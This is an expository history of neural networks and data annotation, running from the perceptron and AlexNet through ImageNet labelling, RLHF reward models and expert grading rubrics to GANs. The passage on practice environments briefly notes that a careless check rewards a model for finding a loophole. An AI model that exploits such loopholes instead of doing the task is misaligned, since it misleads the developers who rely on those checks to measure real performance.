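Frank Rosenblatt, an American psychologist, devised the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall* dates a demonstration of his machine, the Mark I, to 1960. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. During training, the weights stay the same after a correct output. After a wrong "no", the procedure raises the weights of the inputs that were switched on, and after a wrong "yes" it lowers them. If some set of weights can do the task, this procedure finds one.

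For some simple tasks, no such set exists. Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, each on or off, and should answer "yes" only if they differ, a task programmers call XOR, for "exclusive or". Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. When both inputs are off, the total is 0 and the answer must be "no", so *t* is at least 0. When only one input is on, the answer must be "yes", so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*. But then *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*, so it wrongly answers "yes" when both inputs are on.

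Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published much more general results in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They applied each weight to a detector that could cover several points of an image, and asked how many points the detectors needed to cover. According to the lecture notes *Minsky and Papert’s Analysis*, at least one detector has to cover all the points to determine whether an odd number of them are on. XOR is the smallest case, with two points. A small perceptron can distinguish triangles from squares, but only a very large one can determine whether a figure is in one piece.

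These proofs concerned networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. A second layer makes XOR easy. One unit switches on if at least one input is on, another switches on only if both are, and the output is "yes" if the first unit is on and the second is off. In 1969, researchers lacked a good way to train such a network. Many readers nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end, and Lehigh University's *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry* credits the book with making neural networks unpopular for a time.

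In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the research, and that he and Minsky thought neural networks were wasting money and effort. He also pointed out that more than half of the book described things perceptrons could do. He blamed the misreading of the book on a habit in AI of asking whether a mechanism was good instead of which tasks it was good for.

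Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes a controversy over neural networks that was settled against them in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. He argues that technical superiority can't explain how a scientific controversy ends, because that is what the two sides dispute. This is a strong claim, but it fits this episode, since the theorems didn't cover the networks that people abandoned. Money also mattered, and KubeDojo notes that the Navy's support for Rosenblatt was small compared with what DARPA (then ARPA) gave to symbolic AI.

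### Training the middle layers

The middle layers of a neural network are hard to train because nobody knows what their units should produce. Backpropagation solves this by working backwards from the output error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Paul Werbos described the idea in a 1974 dissertation, and several groups discovered it in the 1980s.

Suppose a chain of units has an input of 2 and two weights, 0.5 and 3. The middle unit has the value 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the output is 1 × 3 = 3. If the right answer is 2, the output is too high by 1. A small increase in the second weight raises the output by the same amount, because the middle value is 1. The same increase in the first weight raises the output six times as much, because it is multiplied by the input of 2 and the second weight of 3. Training therefore lowers the first weight six times as much as the second, for example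 from 0.5 to 0.44 and from 3 to 2.99. The new output is 2 × 0.44 × 2.99 ≈ 2.63, which is closer to 2.

One backward pass computes the corresponding figure for every weight in the network. Real networks also make each unit's response nonlinear, because a stack of layers that only multiply and add can compute only what a single such layer can.

A small network trained this way learned XOR in 2,232 repetitions. Papert wondered whether to be more impressed that it had learned the task at all or that it had learned so slowly, and he thought enthusiasts were exaggerating the power of the new methods. His caution looked reasonable for the next two decades, because networks with many layers, which should have been the most powerful, proved very difficult to train.

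### Filters and shared weights

A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that the program slides across an image. At each position, the program multiplies each pixel under the filter by the corresponding weight and adds the results. Suppose two rows of pixels both read 0, 0, 9, 9, where 0 is black and 9 is white. A two-by-two filter has −1 in both left-hand cells and 1 in both right-hand cells. As the filter moves from left to right, the sums are 0, 18 and 0, and the 18 marks the edge between black and white.

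| Columns under the filter | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −0 + 0 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | −0 + 9 − 0 + 9 | 18 |
| 3 and 4 | −9 + 9 − 9 + 9 | 0 |

This filter detects vertical edges where dark turns to light. The grid of results, called a feature map, shows where those edges are in the image. Backpropagation sets the −1s and 1s, so nobody has to choose them. Filters in the next layer work on the feature maps, so they can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners. Most convolutional networks also shrink the maps between layers, so later filters cover more of the original image.

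Using the same filter across the whole image greatly reduces the number of weights. A 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels, so giving every pixel its own connection to every point of a map of the same size would take 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights. A 5 × 5 filter has 25 weights, plus a bias, which is a number added to every result. A layer with 50 such filters would have 50 × 26 = 1,300 numbers to set. A network with fewer weights needs fewer training examples.

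The saving depends on two assumptions about images that people built into the design: that neighbouring pixels are related, and that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting elsewhere. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt of Microsoft Research pointed out that an ordinary network, with every unit connected to every pixel, would give identical results if somebody scrambled the pixels of all the images in the same way, because it makes no use of their arrangement.

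### LeNet and the years of support vector machines

LeCun's group developed its digit readers into LeNet-5, a network with about 60,000 adjustable weights, which it published in 1998. Banks used the group's technology to read cheques. But by then many machine learning researchers preferred support vector machines, which Vladimir Vapnik and others had developed, also at Bell Labs. A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Its training always reaches the same best solution, and theory gave some indication of how well it would perform on new data. Neural networks, which start training from random weights, had neither advantage.

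By 2000, neural networks had gone out of fashion. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt reported in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003) that the organisers of Neural Information Processing Systems, the neural-network researchers' own conference, had noticed in 2000 that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while papers on support vector machines were more likely to be. The correlation could reflect the quality of the submissions, but it would probably not have encouraged doctoral students to work on neural networks.

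The test results gave less reason for the change. On MNIST, a benchmark of 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits, the methods were close:

| Method | Altered copies added to the training images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Shifted, rotated or skewed | 1.4% |
| Improved support vector machine | Shifted, rotated or skewed | 0.6% |
| LeNet-5 | Shifted, rotated or skewed | 0.8% |
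| Ordinary two-layer network | None | 1.6% |
| Ordinary two-layer network | Rubbery distortions | 0.7% |
| Simard's convolutional network | Shifted, rotated or skewed | 0.6% |
| Simard's convolutional network | Rubbery distortions | 0.4% |

The elastic distortions imitated the wobble of a writer's hand. They cut the ordinary network's error by more than half, the largest gain in the table. Simard and colleagues called their 0.4% error rate the best MNIST result they knew of, but their network misclassified only 20 fewer digits in 10,000 than the improved support vector machine. They thought people avoided neural networks because training seemed to require "arcane black magic", and that convolutional networks were awkward to program. So neural networks went out of favour even though they had not lost on MNIST, the small and easy benchmark that suited them best.

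### What learned features replaced

Photographs are harder to classify than digits, and until 2012 the best systems began with measurements that people had designed. The best known was SIFT, which the computer scientist David Lowe developed around 2000. It divides a small patch of the image into 16 cells and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each cell. The resulting 128 numbers stay much the same when the light changes or the object moves slightly.

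Oxford University's team in the 2012 contest took SIFT and colour measurements from patches all over the image, at several scales. It then used a "Fisher vector" of about 135,000 numbers to summarise how these differed from 1,024 typical kinds of patch. A support vector machine for each category scored the vector.

A system like this learned its typical patches and final classifiers from data, but it couldn't learn SIFT itself. If SIFT's 128 numbers left out something that distinguished two breeds of dog, no classifier could recover it. A convolutional network trains its detectors together with its classifier, so an error in classifying a dog can change what the first layer detects.

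### AlexNet

ImageNet is a collection of millions of photographs that people sorted into categories. Its annual contest used about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, and allowed each program five guesses per test image. The error rate was the share of images for which all five were wrong. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, described the entry from the University of Toronto, which they called SuperVision and others later called AlexNet. It had eight layers:

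| Layer | Filters or units | Size of each filter | Approximate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 96 | 11 × 11 × 3 | 35,000 |
| 2, convolutional | 256 | 5 × 5 × 48 | 307,000 |
| 3, convolutional | 384 | 3 × 3 × 256 | 885,000 |
| 4, convolutional | 384 | 3 × 3 × 192 | 664,000 |
| 5, convolutional | 256 | 3 × 3 × 192 | 442,000 |
| 6, fully connected | 4,096 | – | 38 million |
| 7, fully connected | 4,096 | – | 17 million |
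| 8, fully connected | 1,000 | – | 4 million |

The third number in a filter's size is the number of maps it reads. For the first layer, these are the red, green and blue versions of the image. The last layer gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. The five convolutional layers contain only about 4% of the weights, yet removing any one of the middle layers raised the error rate for a single guess by about two percentage points.

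The team trained the network on two graphics processors, chips made for video games that do many simple calculations at once. Each had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so the team put half the filters on each and let the halves exchange results at certain layers. Training took about 90 passes through the images, over five to six days.

Three other techniques mattered most:

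- **Simpler units.** Earlier networks usually passed each unit's total through an S-shaped curve, which is almost flat at both ends, so large totals gave backpropagation hardly any signal to work with. AlexNet's units output the total if it was positive and 0 otherwise. In a test on a smaller network, this made training six times faster.
- **Altered copies.** The team cut 224 × 224 squares out of 256 × 256 images, which gives about 32 × 32 positions, and also used their mirror images. That made 2,048 versions of each picture, though they were very similar. Another technique varied the colour and intensity of the lighting.
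- **Dropout.** For each training image, the program switched off a random half of the units in layers 6 and 7, so no unit could rely on a particular partner. Without this, the network fitted the training images too closely and did worse on new ones.

ImageNet's official results, together with the team's own figures, show how much of the lead came from where:

| Entry | Error, five guesses |
|---|---|
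| AlexNet, seven networks averaged, two of them first trained on extra ImageNet pictures | 15.3% |
| AlexNet, five networks averaged | 16.4% |
| AlexNet, one network | 18.2% |
| University of Tokyo (runner-up) | 26.2% |
| Oxford University | 27.0% |
| Xerox and the French institute INRIA | 27.1% |
| University of Amsterdam | 29.6% |

A single network would have won by eight points, while three good teams using hand-designed features finished within one point of one another. AlexNet also did better than the runner-up on nearly all the categories, according to ImageNet's later analysis. The organisers kept the answers to the test images secret, and a gap of this size left little room for the kind of dispute that Olazaran describes from the 1960s.

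### Old ideas at a new scale

Most of AlexNet's parts were not new in 2012. Convolution and backpropagation dated from the 1980s or earlier, and Simard's group had used altered copies of training images in 2003. Other researchers had already run convolutional networks on graphics processors, and Hinton's own group had introduced the simpler units to another kind of network in 2010. Dropout was a few months old. AlexNet added the division of the network between two processors and some minor refinements that each lowered the error rate by about a percentage point or less. It also combined all these parts for the first time and trained the network on more than a million photographs.

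AlexNet had about 1,000 times as many weights as LeNet-5. It was trained on 20 times as many images as MNIST's training set contains, and the images were far larger. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected their results to improve if they simply waited for faster processors and bigger datasets. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* concludes that deep learning took over AI because it benefited more than its rivals from data and computing power, not because of a major intellectual advance.

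That seems mostly right, but graphics processors were no use to a network that trained too slowly or memorised its examples. The simpler units sped up training, and dropout reduced memorisation. Krizhevsky and colleagues didn't train a 1990s design on the same images and hardware, so nobody can say exactly how much the design changes contributed.

Vision researchers were not in crisis when AlexNet appeared. On the 2010 version of the contest, the best error rate with hand-designed features had fallen from 28.2% to 25.7% by 2011, and AlexNet then reached 17.0%. In a prologue to a 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun's group because a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They wrote this after winning, but it agrees with what Simard's group had reported in 2003. If the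 recollection is accurate, the reviewers wanted to understand how vision could work, and a lower error rate did not satisfy them. That standard lost influence after 2012, although the contest's scoring had not changed.

Convolutional networks took a little longer to displace hand-designed features in harder tasks, such as finding objects within a picture. For that task, ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists one entry with hand-designed features at 19.6% and a convolutional network from New York University at 19.4%, where higher is better. In 2014, a team added Fisher vectors to a convolutional system and scored 30.4%, according to ImageNet, while a plain convolutional baseline from Berkeley scored 34.5%.

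### The researchers who stayed put

A change of method can end researchers' careers or hardly affect them. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2026, first released in 2025), Bao, Lu and Li followed 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), two leading machine-learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012. They tracked the researchers' papers at both conferences until 2022 and treated 2013 as the first year of the deep-learning era.

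They measured persistence by how closely a researcher's papers in one year resembled that researcher's earlier ones. A language model trained on scientific papers turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that papers with similar meanings had similar lists. To keep the comparison fair when a researcher had many old papers and one new one, the program compared equal numbers of each, drawn at random, and averaged the results of 1,000 draws. Scores could range from 0 to 100 and averaged about 41. They measured a paper's impact by its citation rank among all papers at the same conference that year, also from 0 to 100.

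The statistical model includes a separate constant for each researcher and each year, a design called two-way fixed effects. The researcher constants absorb traits that don't change, such as talent, so the estimate comes from comparing each person's more persistent years with their less persistent ones. The year constants absorb whatever affected everybody in a given year. The model also controls for the researcher's results in the previous year, the number of co-authors, how well cited they were and how often they had worked with the researcher before.

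Before 2013, persistence had practically no connection with citation rank. Afterwards, each extra point of persistence was associated with a rank about 0.18 points lower, so a researcher who was ten points more persistent would rank nearly two places lower out of 100. This drop per point was close to zero until 2015 and had grown to about 0.28 by 2022. However, more persistent researchers published more, with about 0.28 more papers a year for every ten extra points. These effects are modest, and the full model accounts for only about 3% of the variation in citation rank that remains after the fixed effects.

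Prolific researchers changed direction least. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with about three more points of persistence, and people in large teams of long-standing collaborators were also slow to change. Past citations made much less difference. Staying put may have been reasonable, since the researchers with the highest output had the most to lose by retraining.

Bao and colleagues don't claim to have shown that persistence caused the lower ranks. Researchers choose whether to change, and those who moved furthest may have had the most transferable skills. The fashion for deep-learning topics explained about a fifth of the penalty. The rest could reflect weaker work or the changing tastes of reviewers and readers, and the data can't separate the two. When the team instead matched 926 pairs of similar researchers, the persistent ones still published more, but the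 difference in impact was only about one point and could have been due to chance. The sample also shrank from 1,398 researchers with papers in 2012 to 588 in 2015. Those who left were mostly junior researchers with few papers, and including them under neutral assumptions made the penalty slightly larger.

The measure is ambiguous because it includes any change of subject, whether towards deep learning or away from it, and somebody who had always worked on neural networks would count as persistent. The team did find that researchers whose work was already close to deep learning published more after 2013. The sample also comes from machine learning in general, while the people whose methods AlexNet beat mostly published at computer vision conferences. So the study is good evidence that the rewards changed in a neighbouring community, but weaker evidence of what happened to the SIFT specialists.

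### Convolution beside transformers

In 2020, researchers at Google introduced the vision transformer, a serious rival to convolutional networks. It cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and processes them much as a language model processes words. In each layer, every patch can draw information from every other patch, and the contents of the patches determine how much. A convolutional filter combines only neighbouring points, so information from opposite corners of an image can be combined only after several layers.

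The transformer makes weaker assumptions about images, so it has to learn more from examples. Google's version did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained only on the contest's images, but better when trained on about 300 million. In 2022, researchers at Meta and Berkeley built ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with larger filters and the training methods developed for transformers. It performed about as well as transformers of its size. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers reported that the two designs did about equally well with similar amounts of compute.

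In 2025 and 2026, transformers are the usual choice for the largest vision models and for systems that combine pictures with text. The biggest model in Meta's DINOv3, released in August 2025, is a transformer with about 7 billion weights, but Meta also trained small convolutional networks, called ConvNeXt, to imitate it for devices with little computing power. Convolutional networks are still common in cameras, phones and factory inspection, and in medical imaging, where labelled scans are scarce and the networks' built-in assumptions about images help. Many vision transformers also contain a convolution. Their first step applies the same weights to every patch of the image, which is equivalent to sliding a 16 × 16 filter across it 16 pixels at a time.

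## ImageNet and the large-scale labelling of data by people

AlexNet learned from 1.2 million photographs whose categories people had checked. This checking is a form of annotation, in which people supply labels, ratings or example answers for training or testing a system. Fei-Fei Li, who started the ImageNet project, wanted researchers to think less about models and more about data. If they did, mass annotation might count as a paradigm of its own. It may instead have been an input, like faster processors, that made other people's methods work.

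### Building ImageNet

Li began the project at Princeton University in 2007, when the most popular recognition dataset covered only 20 kinds of object. She thought that even a very good algorithm would fail on new photographs if its training examples did not reflect the variety of the real world. Few colleagues agreed. "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data," she later recalled, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

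ImageNet's categories came from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms into sets and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, with "husky" under "dog" and "dog" under "mammal". In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) set out to find 500 to 1,000 pictures for most of WordNet's 80,000 or so sets of nouns.

The ImageNet team took candidate pictures from internet search engines. Only about one result in ten matched its category, so they needed more than 10,000 candidates per category. To find enough, they added words from broader categories, searching for "whippet dog" as well as "whippet", and translated the searches into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

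People then had to throw out the wrong pictures. Li first planned to use students, and Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, reconstruct how long the work would have taken. Checking 10,000 candidates in each of 40,000 categories three times required 1.2 billion judgements, which would take one person 19 years at two a second without a break. The team also considered letting programs do some of the sorting, but decided that a dataset made that way could only be as good as the best programs of the time.

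A student then told Li about Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can post small tasks and pay people to do them. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries worked on ImageNet between 2007 and 2010. Each task showed the worker a category's definition, a link to Wikipedia and a batch of pictures, and the worker clicked on the pictures that contained the object.

ImageNet had 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories in 2009. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, report that it had 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories in August 2014. ImageNet's annual contest used only 1,000 of the categories, with about 1.4 million pictures in 2012. PASCAL VOC, the European contest on which the organisers modelled theirs, had about 22,000 pictures in 20 categories that year.

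### Why voting works, and when it fails

Some workers were careless and others misunderstood the task, so the team asked several people about each picture. If three workers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, or 94.2% with five workers. Voting makes things worse if the workers are usually wrong. If three workers are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

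Some categories needed more votes than others. For each one, Deng and colleagues had at least ten people judge a sample of pictures, and used the results to estimate how likely a picture was to be right after any given set of votes. Their estimates for two categories were:

| Votes so far | Cat | Burmese cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |
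| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The ImageNet team then collected votes on each remaining picture until the estimated probability that its label was correct passed a threshold. A separate group of people checked 80 categories and judged an average of 99.7% of the pictures to be correctly labelled.

The arithmetic holds only if workers make their mistakes independently. If the same 20% of pictures fool every worker, the majority is right 80% of the time however many people vote. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) asked 20 wildlife specialists to examine the contest's pictures of wild animals. In an extreme case, at least 48 of the 50 pictures labelled as black-footed ferrets, a rare American species, showed something else, mostly pet ferrets indoors. The search engines had probably returned these pictures because of the photographers' misleading captions, and the workers did not know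 the difference. If the people who checked the 80 categories in 2009 were not specialists either, they could have missed similar errors.

Extra workers help more when a task is hard because it takes attention than when it takes knowledge. *Microsoft COCO* (2014), a dataset of everyday scenes, had eight workers look for the objects in each picture. Several workers together found more of the objects than any single expert did.

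### What the audits found

Three groups of researchers have checked the contest's validation set, 50,000 pictures that most researchers use as a test:

| Audit | Pictures checked | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues, 2021 | 5,440 that a program found suspicious | At least 5.8% of the whole set |
| Luccioni and Rolnick, 2022 | All 13,450 of wild animals | 12.3%, from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles |
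| Volkov and colleagues, 2026 | All 50,000 | About 12% |

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a program to flag labels that looked unlikely and showed each flagged picture to five Mechanical Turk workers. They counted an error if fewer than three workers supported the original label. Their figure is a minimum, because nobody checked the pictures the program did not flag. They also found 15 faulty labels in MNIST's test set, on which Simard's convolutional network had beaten the improved support vector machine by only 20 digits.

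Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, trained seven annotators, who worked through related categories together and revised the definitions as they went. A third of the pictures contained objects from more than one category. For example, a photograph labelled only "computer mouse" also showed a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone. Another 3.8% contained nothing from the 1,000 categories.

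Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting these errors left the order of the models unchanged. But larger models were more likely to reproduce the wrong labels, because they had learned the dataset's systematic mistakes. On Volkov and colleagues' new labels, the score of the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while that of EVA-02, one of the models trained on ImageNet's own categories, stayed at about 91%. Part of GPT-5.4's gain comes from more lenient scoring, which now accepts any of several correct answers. Even so, the old labels favoured models that had learned ImageNet's labelling patterns.

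### The workers and the categories

Mechanical Turk made ImageNet affordable partly because its workers earned so little. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) covers 2,676 workers who did 3.8 million tasks. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than $7.25, the American federal minimum wage. These figures include unpaid time, such as time spent looking for tasks or doing work that the customer rejected. The average customer paid more than $11 an hour, but lower-paying customers posted far more of the work. The study covers the whole website, some years after ImageNet, so it doesn't show what Li's workers earned. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) classes their work as "ghost work", a term coined by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri.

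The choice of categories caused a different problem. WordNet includes insults, and Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and the artist Trevor Paglen found some of them used as labels for photographs of strangers. Their essay *Excavating AI* describes a young man drinking beer whose label was "alcoholic" and a smiling woman in a bikini whose label was "slut". More votes could not have fixed these labels, because a photograph doesn't show whether somebody is an alcoholic.

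ImageNet's own team reached a similar conclusion. In 2009, it had removed the categories that WordNet marked as offensive, but many other offensive ones remained. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, asked 12 graduate students to review all 2,832 categories of people. The students judged 1,593 unsafe, either offensive in themselves or likely to offend if misapplied. The team thought that only 158 of the rest could be recognised by sight, unlike "philanthropist", for example. The unsafe categories contained about 600,000 pictures, roughly half of ImageNet's pictures of people, and The Art Newspaper (2019) reported that the team would remove them. The contest was largely unaffected because its only categories of people were scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

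### A paradigm or an input?

ImageNet was an exemplar in Kuhn's sense. Li and Deng list imitators such as MusicNet, SpaceNet and Medical ImageNet. In *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, Li and Krishna (2022) recall that paying attention to data was "fairly contrarian" when the project began, so ImageNet changed what some researchers thought worth doing.

The case for a separate paradigm is weaker on the other tests. The standard of success was familiar, because ImageNet's contest followed PASCAL VOC and, more distantly, DARPA's speech contests. Researchers kept designing models rather than switching to labelling data. Some teams used hand-designed features and others used neural networks, but they trained on the same pictures, and the labels did not favour either method in advance. Researchers also mostly ignored WordNet's hierarchy, one of the project's most distinctive features.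 Li and Deng noted in 2017 that most work still used about one million of the 15 million pictures.

An experiment described by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems suggests that even the careful checking was not essential to the contest's results. Its researchers built ImageNot, a dataset with the same size and number of categories as the contest's, but they chose pictures from the web by their captions, and nobody checked them. Well-known image-recognition models ranked in the same order on both datasets. However, the experiment took place long after the contest and tested models that researchers had developed with ImageNet's help. People also wrote the captions, so ImageNot replaced paid labour with unpaid labour.

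Oppenlaender, Gadiraju and Hosio (2025), in *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?*, looked for a paradigm shift at the conference on human computation and crowdsourcing, where specialists in organising such work publish. They converted the titles of its 250 papers from 2013 to 2024 into numbers, much as Bao and colleagues had done with machine-learning papers, and measured how far the average moved each year. A paradigm shift should have produced a sudden jump, but the topics drifted from about 2018, away from labelling and towards how people work with AI. Oppenlaender and colleagues thought the field might be in crisis, because language models can now do much of the work it studied, but they found no paradigm shift. A modest jump would be hard to detect from only the titles of about 21 papers a year. They also describe paid crowdsourcing as "instrumental" to progress in AI, which suggests that they see it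 as an input to that progress.

### Ratings for language models

A photograph of a whippet has a correct label, but a request to explain the moon landing has many good answers, so it is easier to ask people which of two answers they prefer than to label one as correct. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied this method to programs that learn by trial and reward. People watched pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour and chose the better one, and a second model learned to predict their choices.

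The second model, now usually called a reward model, gives each answer a score. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where e is about 2.718. Equal scores give 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Chess ratings work in the same way, and a gap of 1 here corresponds to about 174 Elo points. During training, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. With a gap of 1 in favour of A, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if the person chooses B, so surprising choices change the scores most.

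OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. It hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, according to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022). The contractors wrote good answers to users' requests, and OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. It used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers would get higher scores from the reward model. OpenAI used about 13,000 requests for the written answers and 33,000 for the rankings, far less annotation than ImageNet needed.

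Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, reported that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Some of the judges had also supplied the training data, but a separate group had similar preferences. The result shows that the small model was better at giving people what they asked for, not that it knew more, and it still made up facts. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

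The contractors agreed with one another only about three-quarters of the time. When people compare two answers, a minority vote may reflect a reasonable difference in taste, whereas for a label such as "whippet" it is probably a mistake. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors, who mostly spoke English, did not represent everyone the models would affect. They suggested giving more weight to the judgements of members of a minority group when a text might harm that group.

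### Specialists, grading criteria and practice environments

As language models improved, ordinary workers became less able to judge their answers, so developers began to pay doctors, lawyers, programmers and scientists to write difficult tasks and the criteria for grading them. Li and Krishna say that Mechanical Turk workers are also not qualified to label medical images.

For HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI released in May 2025, 262 doctors wrote more than 48,000 criteria for grading answers in 5,000 conversations. Each criterion is worth up to ten points or carries a penalty. If a user reports sudden chest pain, the criteria might award 10 points for advice to call an ambulance and 5 for asking about breathlessness, and deduct 8 for advice to wait until morning. An answer that only recommends the ambulance would get 10 points out of 15, or 67%. A language model checks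 each answer against the criteria, so the criteria for one conversation can be used to grade any number of answers. Developers can also use such scores as rewards in training.

Other contractors build practice environments for reinforcement learning. An environment might contain a copy of an online shop, an instruction to order a particular printer, and a program that checks the basket afterwards. Office work has no built-in rules for judging success, as Go does, so somebody has to write them. A careless check will reward a model for finding a loophole.

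Labelling data has become a large business. Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, partly to hire its chief executive. Reuters reported the following month that a competitor, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024. Mercor, which recruits specialists, said in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on practice environments over the following year. Anthropic's spending was only under discussion, and Mercor had an interest in impressing investors, but together the reports suggest that developers were paying far more for each judgement than ImageNet had.

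Models now do some of the judging. In Anthropic's "constitutional AI" method, published in 2022, people wrote a list of principles and a model used it to choose the less harmful of two answers. People continued to rate helpfulness. For image labels, Volkov and colleagues concluded that a language model alone does better than untrained crowd workers, and that trained people working with a model do better than either. When GPT-4o disagreed with their annotators on difficult pictures, the annotators fully or partly accepted its answer about half the time. Volkov and colleagues warn that a benchmark labelled by a model may measure only how closely other models agree with that model. Li's team had much the same objection to machine sorting.

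### Did self-supervised learning make labels unnecessary?

In self-supervised learning, a program makes its own training tasks from unlabelled data, such as predicting the next word of a text. Yann LeCun, one of its best-known advocates, compared intelligence to a cake in a 2016 talk: learning without labels was the cake, learning from labels the icing, and reinforcement learning the cherry on top. The comparison has held up well as a description of where most training data comes from. GPT-3 learned from hundreds of billions of unlabelled words, and Meta trained DINOv3 on about 1.7 billion unlabelled images.

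But researchers still need labelled pictures to teach DINOv3 the names of ImageNet's categories and to test whether it has learned them. InstructGPT is stronger evidence that labels remained necessary, because a small amount of human judgement made a model more useful to people than a hundredfold increase in size had. Self-supervision ended the need to label every training example, but it also produced models good enough to make specialists' judgement worth paying for.

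The best recent evidence that models can be trained without annotators is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025. It improved at mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning alone, with no human examples of reasoning to copy, though it needed problems with answers that a program could check. Its written reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek first trained the released model, R1, on several thousand clearer examples that human annotators had helped to edit.

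## Generative adversarial networks and their replacement by diffusion models

The image networks in the last two cases sort existing pictures into categories. A generative model produces new text, images or other data resembling its training data, and in the early 2010s neural networks were much worse at this than at sorting. The generative adversarial network (GAN), proposed in 2014, changed that for images by training two networks against each other, and it led image generation for several years. But the best-known image generators of 2022, such as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, used diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step.

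### The generator and the discriminator

Ian Goodfellow was a student at the University of Montreal when he devised generative adversarial networks. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) compares the method's two networks, the generator and the discriminator, to counterfeiters and police. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes an image and gives the probability that it came from the training set rather than the generator.

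Training alternates between the two networks. It first adjusts the discriminator to tell real images from generated ones, then adjusts the generator so that the discriminator gives its images higher probabilities of being real. Backpropagation through the discriminator computes how each pixel should change to raise that probability. The two networks have different jobs, unlike the copies of one network that competed at the same game in AlphaGo's self-play.

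Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the contest as a minimax problem, with D standing for the discriminator's probability:

V = average of log D(real image) + average of log(1 − D(generated image))

Training the discriminator raises V, and training the generator lowers it. If D is 0.9 for a real photograph and 0.2 for a generated one, V is log 0.9 + log 0.8 = −0.33. If the generator improves until D is 0.6 for its image, V falls to log 0.9 + log 0.4 = −1.02.

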